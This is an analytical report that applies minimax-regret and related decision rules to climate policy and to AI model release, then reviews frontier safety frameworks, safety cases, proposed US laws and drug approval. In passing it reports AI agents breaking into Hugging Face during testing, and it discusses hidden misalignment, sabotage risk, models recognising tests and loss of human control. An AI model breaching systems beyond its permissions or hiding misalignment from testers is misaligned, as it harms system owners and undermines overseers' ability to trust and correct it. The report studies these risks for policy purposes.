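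The same quotient also tells a certain kind of Bayesian when to release. Suppose this person thinks net welfare will be either 0.93 or −M, with nothing in between, and gives the bad state a probability of p. Release is worthwhile if

(1 − p) · 0.93 − p · M > 0, which gives p < 0.93/(0.93 + M)

With M at 0.57, the limit is 62%, the same figure as in the game against Nature. With M at 93, it is 1%. The share balances the regret from the two possible errors, and the probability balances the expected gain and loss. They are equal because both solve the same equation.

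*Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* warns that people sometimes confuse the worst-case and minimax-regret rules, which lead to the same choice only in special cases. One such case is an all-or-nothing release with M above 0.93. If the developer can divide the release, the two rules never quite agree, but at large M their choices differ by at most 1% of use.

Even that small release makes sense only if releasing the system less widely reduces the harm. If even a small release could cause the full harm, the developer withholds the system under either rule.

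A Bayesian's decision now depends on small differences between small probabilities. Suppose M is 93 and two developers put the probability of the bad state at 0.5% and 2%. The first expects a net welfare of 0.46 and releases, while the second expects −0.95 and withholds. In the main case, both would release.

Tests do little to settle this disagreement. A trial with no sign of disaster would change the second developer's decision only if the trial had at least a 51% chance of exposing a catastrophic system. In the earlier example of a rare disaster, a year-long trial on 1% of use had only about a 5% chance of doing so.

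### Fat tails

So far M has been a single number, but disasters vary in size. Suppose a developer gives a probability of 0.1% to a loss of 93, 0.01% to a loss of 930, and so on, with the probability falling tenfold each time the loss grows tenfold. Each size adds 0.093 to the expected loss. Five sizes add up to about 0.47, so release still looks worthwhile, but ten add up to 0.93 and cancel the whole expected gain. If the probability instead fell a hundredfold each time the loss grew tenfold, the total would never exceed about 0.10, however many sizes were included. The decision therefore depends on how fast probability falls with size for disasters that nobody has observed.

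Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that limited data tend to produce *fat tails*, in which the probability of extreme events falls more slowly than exponentially. His argument concerns y, the growth of consumption (on a logarithmic scale) between now and the distant future, after subtracting climate damage:

1. If people knew how widely y could vary, a normal distribution might describe it, and extreme losses would have almost no probability.
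2. In practice they have to estimate that spread from n observations and a prior of strength k. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a distribution whose tail shrinks only in proportion to 1/|y|ⁿ⁺ᵏ.
3. As people get poorer, an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable to them. Its value grows in proportion to e^(−ηy), where η measures aversion to risk.
4. For very negative y, the exponential in step 3 grows faster than the probability in step 2 shrinks. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, however large n is.

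Weitzman called this the *dismal theorem*. To get a finite answer, he set a minimum level of consumption, based on how much a society would pay to reduce the probability of its own destruction. If that minimum is fixed, enough data will make outcomes near it too unlikely to matter. But for any fixed amount of data, outcomes near the minimum will still matter if it is set low enough.

The choice of floor greatly affects how much people should be willing to give up to avoid a catastrophe. For an individual, the value of avoiding death is very roughly 100 times yearly consumption. If the corresponding figure for civilisation were 1,000, Weitzman calculates that people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of civilisation ending. With a figure of 100, the same formula gives 33%.

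### Objections to the dismal theorem

The climate economist Nordhaus stresses that the theorem holds only when fat tails are combined with strong risk aversion. The running example has no risk aversion, and its losses have a limit, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

Capping losses or choosing a prior that gives very wide spreads almost no probability can also remove the infinity. Weitzman accepted this but thought the practical problem remained, because the answer then depends on a cap or prior that nobody can justify with data. The running example has this problem, since every result at the start of this section depends on M.

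A more practical worry is that a precautionary principle this strong could block all progress. Weitzman raised this himself and admitted he did not have a full answer. He wanted people to decide case by case whether they know enough to put an upper limit on the total damage. An AI system that can only sort one company's invoices has such a limit, because at worst it ruins that company's accounts. A limit is much harder to name for a system that can find security flaws in widely used software.

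Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of possible catastrophes, along with pandemics and asteroids. He thought climate change was more worrying than the others, but said this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". He estimated a 5% chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C, but called this estimate extremely crude.

### Climate policy across competing models

Some of the most developed applications of minimax regret to very large losses are in climate policy. Climate models disagree, and researchers often average their results, although nobody has a reliable way to weight the models. In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) treated the disagreement as partial identification and compared policies by their largest regret, which requires no weights.

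*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) added disagreement about the discount rate, which determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one. Pairing each of six climate models with each of seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, gives 42 possible states of the world. The 43 candidate policies are the best policy for each state and a policy of not cutting emissions.

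The estimated losses depend heavily on the discount rate. In one climate model, at a discount rate of 5%, doing nothing costs 0.79% of discounted future world output and the best policy costs 0.51%. At a rate of 1%, doing nothing costs 42.02% and the best policy costs 3.51%.

| Policy | Largest regret, % of discounted world output |
|---|---|
| No cuts in emissions | 44.2 |
| Best for a 7% rate and the least sensitive climate model | 13.5 |
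| Best for a 1% rate and the most sensitive climate model | 0.53 |
| Minimax-regret choice: best for a 2% rate and the second most sensitive model | 0.27 |

A planner using the worst-case rule would choose the third policy, because climate change is most costly with a 1% rate and the most sensitive model. That policy's largest regret is close to that of the minimax-regret choice, so the two rules lead to similar policies here, as they do in the running example when M is large.

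DeCanio and colleagues repeated the calculation for nine combinations of abatement costs and climate damage. The minimax-regret policy always used a 2% discount rate, and in seven of the nine cases it kept peak warming below 2°C. They see this as a new reason to use a low rate. But the result depends on which rates they included. According to their table of regrets, leaving out the 1% rate would change the chosen rate to 3%.

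*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 combinations of climate and economic models. Under the minimax-regret policy, the world stops adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than under a policy that treats all 100 as equally likely. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused an average regret about four times as high as emitting that much too little, and a maximum regret about fifteen times as high.

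Aversion to regret may not explain the whole thirty-year gap. The candidate policy with the lowest *average* regret also reaches zero emissions by 2050. If all models count equally and regret is measured in units of welfare, minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare. Part of the gap must therefore come from the units or from the list of candidate policies.

Both studies favour rapid emissions cuts partly because the cuts could be expensive but not disastrous. Weitzman pointed out that some proposed solutions to climate change, such as geoengineering, may have fat tails of their own.

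### Dividing a laboratory's computing power

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to a hypothetical AI company. At full speed, the company uses 50% of its computing power to make its models stronger (capability research), 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Its AI outperforms top human experts after 18 months. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

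Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. This figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and is not an estimate. Gan also runs the main comparisons with 25%. The regrets below depend on the probability assumed.

A regulator wants to fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possible safety technologies: a baseline, nine that change one feature, and three that combine several changes. For example, safety research might be only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, its results might apply less well to stronger models, or danger might continue after the 18 months' work is complete.

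The regulator compares 11,804 rules, each with constant shares. The shares vary on a grid in steps of half a percentage point, from 2% to 50% for capability research and from 5% to 70% for safety, with at least 1% for customers. In all 13 technologies, the chosen rule must not delay any stage of development by more than 12 months and must keep the loss of customer services within a budget. Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best rule on the grid for the true technology.

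| Budget for lost services | Can customers use the computing power that capability research frees when it ends? | Capability research | Safety research | Largest regret, percentage points | Largest regret without spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | Yes | 50.0% | 14.5% | 5.90 | 0.00 |
| 11.5% | No | 41.0% | 14.0% | 4.86 | 0.15 |
| 34.5% | Yes | 49.5% | 30.5% | 6.52 | 0.28 |
| 34.5% | No | 29.5% | 27.0% | 7.37 | 0.10 |
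| 69.1% | Yes | 36.5% | 41.5% | 7.78 | 0.17 |
| 69.1% | No | 21.5% | 41.0% | 8.36 | 0.17 |

In ten of the 13 technologies, the regulator loses almost nothing by committing early. The best affordable rule is nearly the same in all ten, so however a Bayesian weights them, the chosen rule is within 0.28 points of the best on average.

The large regrets come from the three technologies with *capability spillover*, in which safety research also makes the models stronger. Moving computing power into safety then causes less delay and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew about the spillover could justify more safety research. With the smallest budget, and if customers can use the freed computing power, finding out whether spillover exists would cut the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. A regulator therefore has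 a reason to study spillover first, though Gan assumes that the answer would be free and certain.

A rule can have a small regret and still carry a large risk. Under the first rule in the table, the probability of catastrophe is 58% in the baseline and over 99% if the full danger continues after development ends. Regret can still be close to zero because every available rule is nearly as bad. Every rule also requires the company to finish development within 30 months, so the regulator never compares them with stopping. Adding stopping as an option could make all the regrets much larger.

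Restricting the rule to constant shares also increases the risk of catastrophe. In the baseline, a rule that puts more computing power into safety early on lowers the probability of catastrophe by a further 6.7 percentage points, more than the largest regret in the first row.

### Who sets the worst loss

When M is large, making it ten times larger cuts the minimax-regret share to about a tenth, so whoever sets M largely determines the decision. Experts may disagree about M. In the ransomware study described earlier, they disagreed more about the damage from an attack than about probabilities.

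A company has a reason to choose a low figure for the worst possible loss, because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose the worst loss to society is 93 per planned use, but the company would go bankrupt at 5. If the company counted only its own losses, it would release the system at any probability of disaster below about 16%, while a regulator who counted everyone's losses would require a probability below 1%. Weitzman would put the burden of proof on whoever leaves out the extreme losses.

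DeCanio and colleagues suggest that minimax regret could help people with different values agree, because it limits the largest loss from anyone's point of view. In their study it produced a compromise, since the chosen 2% rate was not the lowest on the list. Applied to M, the same idea would let whoever names the highest figure control the result, because only the largest loss on the list affects the regret from release.

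### When withholding could also be catastrophic

The comparison changes if withholding a system could also lead to disaster, as in the earlier cyberattack example. Suppose the outcome of release could be up to 93 units better than that of withholding in one state and 93 units worse in another. The minimax-regret share is then 93/(93 + 93), or 50%, instead of 1%. Withholding is also no longer automatically the better choice under the worst-case rule.

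A Bayesian now has to compare the small probability that release causes a disaster with the small probability that it prevents one. If the ordinary gain from release is still 0.93, release is worthwhile as long as the first probability exceeds the second by no more than about one percentage point. Pre-release tests can provide some evidence about what the system might do, but very little about what would happen without it.

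The case for the 50% release also depends on both disasters shrinking in proportion. If they don't, releasing to half of users could be enough to cause one disaster and too little to prevent the other. The worst case would then be worse than under either full release or no release.

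## How developers and governments decide now

Large AI companies publish *frontier safety frameworks*, which explain how they test their strongest models for dangerous abilities and how they respond to the results. These documents state release rules in words rather than formulas, so any match with the worst-case, Bayesian or minimax-regret rule is an interpretation.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

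OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its obligations under Californian and European rules. Both use *capability thresholds*, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, the company must also sufficiently minimise the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release.

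Crossing a threshold therefore leads to more safeguards, but not necessarily to withholding the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Its agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

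By 1 September, further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra met the threshold. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI, explains that the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and then released the model.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had a similar rule. If a model reached a "critical capability level", the company would make it generally available only after an internal body approved a *safety case* for it, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

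OpenAI treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, as Barnett and Thiergart recommend. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This resembles acting on the worst end of the range, but only for the model's abilities, because OpenAI can still release the model if it thinks the safeguards are good enough. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models this way as something OpenAI has done, not as a rule it must follow.

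OpenAI says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability. For example, a model that fails an easy version of a task will probably fail a harder one. But this inference relies on a form of bounded variation, an assumption about how much the model's performance could improve with better tools or instructions. Before the Naptime project, a developer who assumed the improvement would be small would have been badly wrong.

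For harmful manipulation, such as election interference, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than tests before it, so in practice a lack of pre-release evidence about manipulation does not delay the release.

### How much remaining risk is acceptable

OpenAI estimates the *residual risk*, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If this is above an acceptable level, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards. It also allows for "appropriate safety margins". This resembles the harm thresholds described earlier, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* does not specify how large the margins should be.

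The margin can determine the decision. Suppose the developer in the main case accepts a harm rate of up to 10% and expects a rate of 25% in untested use. The expected overall rate is then 0.007 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 8.2%, so the developer releases the system if it adds no margin. A margin of 2 percentage points raises the figure to 10.2%, so the developer withholds the system. A margin of 7.5 points raises it to 15.7%, the highest rate the filter allows. Here, using no margin leads to the same choice as the Bayesian rule, and a margin of 7.5 points leads to the same choice as the worst-case rule.

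The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) similarly requires companies that sign it to define and justify the level of risk they will accept, with a margin for uncertainty about their tests and safeguards. The burden is on the company, which may release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable by the standard it proposed. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

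When OpenAI decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, it considers how likely and how large the harms are and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Its description of this decision does not mention the benefits users would lose if it withheld the model. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only severe harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, so a system that did net harm through millions of small mistakes could still pass.

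### An inconclusive result for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic got an inconclusive result when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One of its thresholds at the time, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic had to write a detailed case identifying the main risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them.

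Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It had anticipated this problem when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, and promised a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model. It released Opus 4.6 and published the report on 10 February.

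Anthropic therefore acted on its best judgement about the threshold, but did some of what crossing it would have required. This resembles a Bayesian decision with some precaution against being wrong. A developer that decided by the worst case would have treated the threshold as crossed. Anthropic had done something close to this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for weapons because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them.

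The sabotage report let outsiders challenge the company's reasoning, but it could not make the underlying tests more conclusive. The company that judged whether the threshold was met also stood to gain from the release.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced its policy with a new version. The version now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets a much higher threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. For example, if models' effective scale had been growing ninefold each year, doubling the pace would mean growth of about 81-fold a year.

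Anthropic revised this definition in July to settle a difficult case, in which AI tools make research much faster but progress from other sources slows, so the overall rate stays the same. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement. The change makes the decision depend less on how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. The drawback is that AI could be doing much of the research before the threshold is crossed.

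### Weighing risks against benefits

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The benefits lost by withholding a model can therefore count in favour of release, so the process is closer to judging expected net welfare than to applying a harm threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. But the policy has no formula for comparing risks with benefits, and does not specify what to do if the range for net welfare includes both gains and losses.

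Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also uses the language of probability. It claims that "expected harm from known misalignment is low" and that hidden, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports the second claim with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

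The four arguments are weaker together if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability of hidden misalignment, and each argument alone would cut the odds to a third of their previous value. If the arguments are independent, the probability falls to about 1.2%. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, they might count as only one argument, which would leave the probability at 25%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could weaken all four arguments.

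According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that developers of models that could help make biological weapons provide a "strong argument" that people who use or steal the models won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet some of these standards, but does not commit to following all of them if its competitors don't.

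### Comparing a release with what rivals offer

Anthropic made the change because one company's pause might not make the world safer if less careful companies carried on. Its policy therefore allows *marginal risk analysis*, an argument that its systems add relatively little risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. This resembles a comparison with a status quo that includes rivals' systems.

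The argument can change the decision in the main case. Suppose a rival offers the same system without the filter, and some people would use the rival's system if the developer withheld its own. Suppose also that the filter stops half of harmful outputs in all uses, so the rival's harm rate is twice the developer's. If a is the harm rate of the unfiltered system in untested use, each use is worth 0.93 − 1.5a with the developer's system and 0.86 − 3a with the rival's.

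| Share of use that would move to the rival | Net welfare of release compared with withholding |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.57 to 0.93 |
| 20% | −0.14 to 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.07 to 1.57 |

If more than about 27% of use would move to the rival, release dominates withholding, even though the system might do net harm. At exactly 50%, the unknown harm rate cancels out of the comparison. But a developer cannot learn how many people would switch by testing its model, and it has a reason to overestimate the number if it wants to release. Two companies could also each use the other's release to justify their own, although society might be better off if both withheld.

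Anthropic has some protections against misuse of the marginal risk argument. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must also approve the decision. The company must publish what it knows about competitors, how this affected its assessment, and what it has done to encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small.

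Anthropic's obligation to delay also depends on evidence about its competitors. If it has a model above the threshold for automated research and "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match their safety measures, and delay if necessary.

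Anthropic expects that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether either condition applies. In that case its commitment to delay may not take effect, although the company can still choose to wait. OpenAI, by contrast, has sometimes added safeguards because it was uncertain about a model's abilities.

OpenAI has a similar exception. It says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

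### Stages, safety cases and delays

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages for managing a model: research, use by staff, and release to customers. The company reviews a model before moving it to the next stage. It keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests and monitors their behaviour during use by staff, and adds protections against large-scale misuse for release to customers.

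This resembles a fractional release that grows as evidence arrives, but OpenAI does not set the number of users by balancing the possible regret from harm and from missed benefits. Staff are not a random sample of future users, so their experience is better evidence about whether a model misbehaves during ordinary work than about what attackers will do with it.

Some risks arise during research. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release, so a decision rule applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

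OpenAI has started to apply its rules earlier. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

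Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer and make it easier to see which assumptions a decision depends on. In the running example, the company would have to explain in its safety case why it expects the filter to stop at least half of harmful outputs in untested uses. It would still need a rule for what to do if reviewers found the explanation only partly convincing.

A developer can also respond to doubt by waiting. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic postponed a model on 30 November 2026 to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. The decision shows that Anthropic can put the burden on itself even when its policy does not require a delay.

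A short delay loses much less of a system's benefit than withholding it permanently. Suppose the developer in the main case expects steady usage for a year before replacing its system. If the system turns out to be good, a six-week delay loses about 0.11 units per planned use, compared with 0.93 for never releasing it. If engineers could use the six weeks to raise the filter's guarantee from 50% to 70%, release would dominate withholding.

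### Who must act when the law is silent on the evidence

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes writing some of these practices into law. The legislation would be based on risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the development of frontier AI.

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article published that month by the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal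 safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others.

The same evidence can lead to opposite results depending on whether a regulator has to block a release or a developer has to get approval for it. In the main case, a regulator that had to show net harm before blocking the system could not do so, and the developer could release it. If the developer instead had to show a net benefit to get approval, it could not do so either and would have to withhold the system. The outcome depends on who has to prove their case as well as on how strong the evidence must be.

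The table shows how the main rules treat uncertainty. The last column is an interpretation in every case.

| Rule | If the evidence is inconclusive | Do forgone benefits count? | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limit on residual risk | Safety margins apply, and further safeguards may be needed | Not in the description of the decision | Harm threshold |
| EU code of practice | The developer must allow for uncertainty in its safety margin | Depends on how the developer justifies its criteria | Harm threshold |
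| Anthropic's risk-benefit determination | Two executives decide | Yes | Bayesian rule, without explicit numbers |
| Anthropic's marginal risk analysis | The board and trust must also approve if the analysis plays a major role | Yes | Comparison with the status quo |
| OpenAI's staged reviews | The model can stay at its current stage | Depends on the review | Fractional release, mainly for learning |
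| Approval under the MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Depends on the regulator's standard | Burden of proof on the developer |

### What drug approval adds

Drug regulators have decades of experience with incomplete evidence. Since 1962, the United States has required a company to provide "substantial evidence" that a new drug works before selling it. If the evidence is insufficient, the FDA can refuse approval and ask for more. The burden of proof is on the company, as it would be under the MONITOR Act.

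The FDA weighs each drug's benefits against its risks rather than applying a single harm threshold to all drugs. It may approve a cancer drug with dangerous side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill.

The FDA approves drugs without knowing all of their effects. If none of 3,000 trial patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. The agency therefore collects reports after approval and restricts who can prescribe or receive some risky drugs. These restrictions are similar to giving only vetted users access to an AI model's most dangerous functions.

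The FDA can sometimes approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate outcome, as long as the company confirms the benefit later. This *accelerated approval* gets useful drugs to patients sooner, but a provisional decision can last for years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The drug did not work in a larger trial reported in 2019, but the agency did not withdraw approval until 2023. A regulator that allows an AI system on similar terms would need a deadline for the missing evidence and a quick way to end the release if the results are bad.

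Approving a drug is easier than approving an AI system in two respects. A drug stays chemically the same after its trial, and most of its side effects fall on the patients who take it. A regulator that weighed only the benefits and risks to an AI system's users would miss the harm to other people, such as hospital patients when someone uses the system to help attack the hospital's computers.
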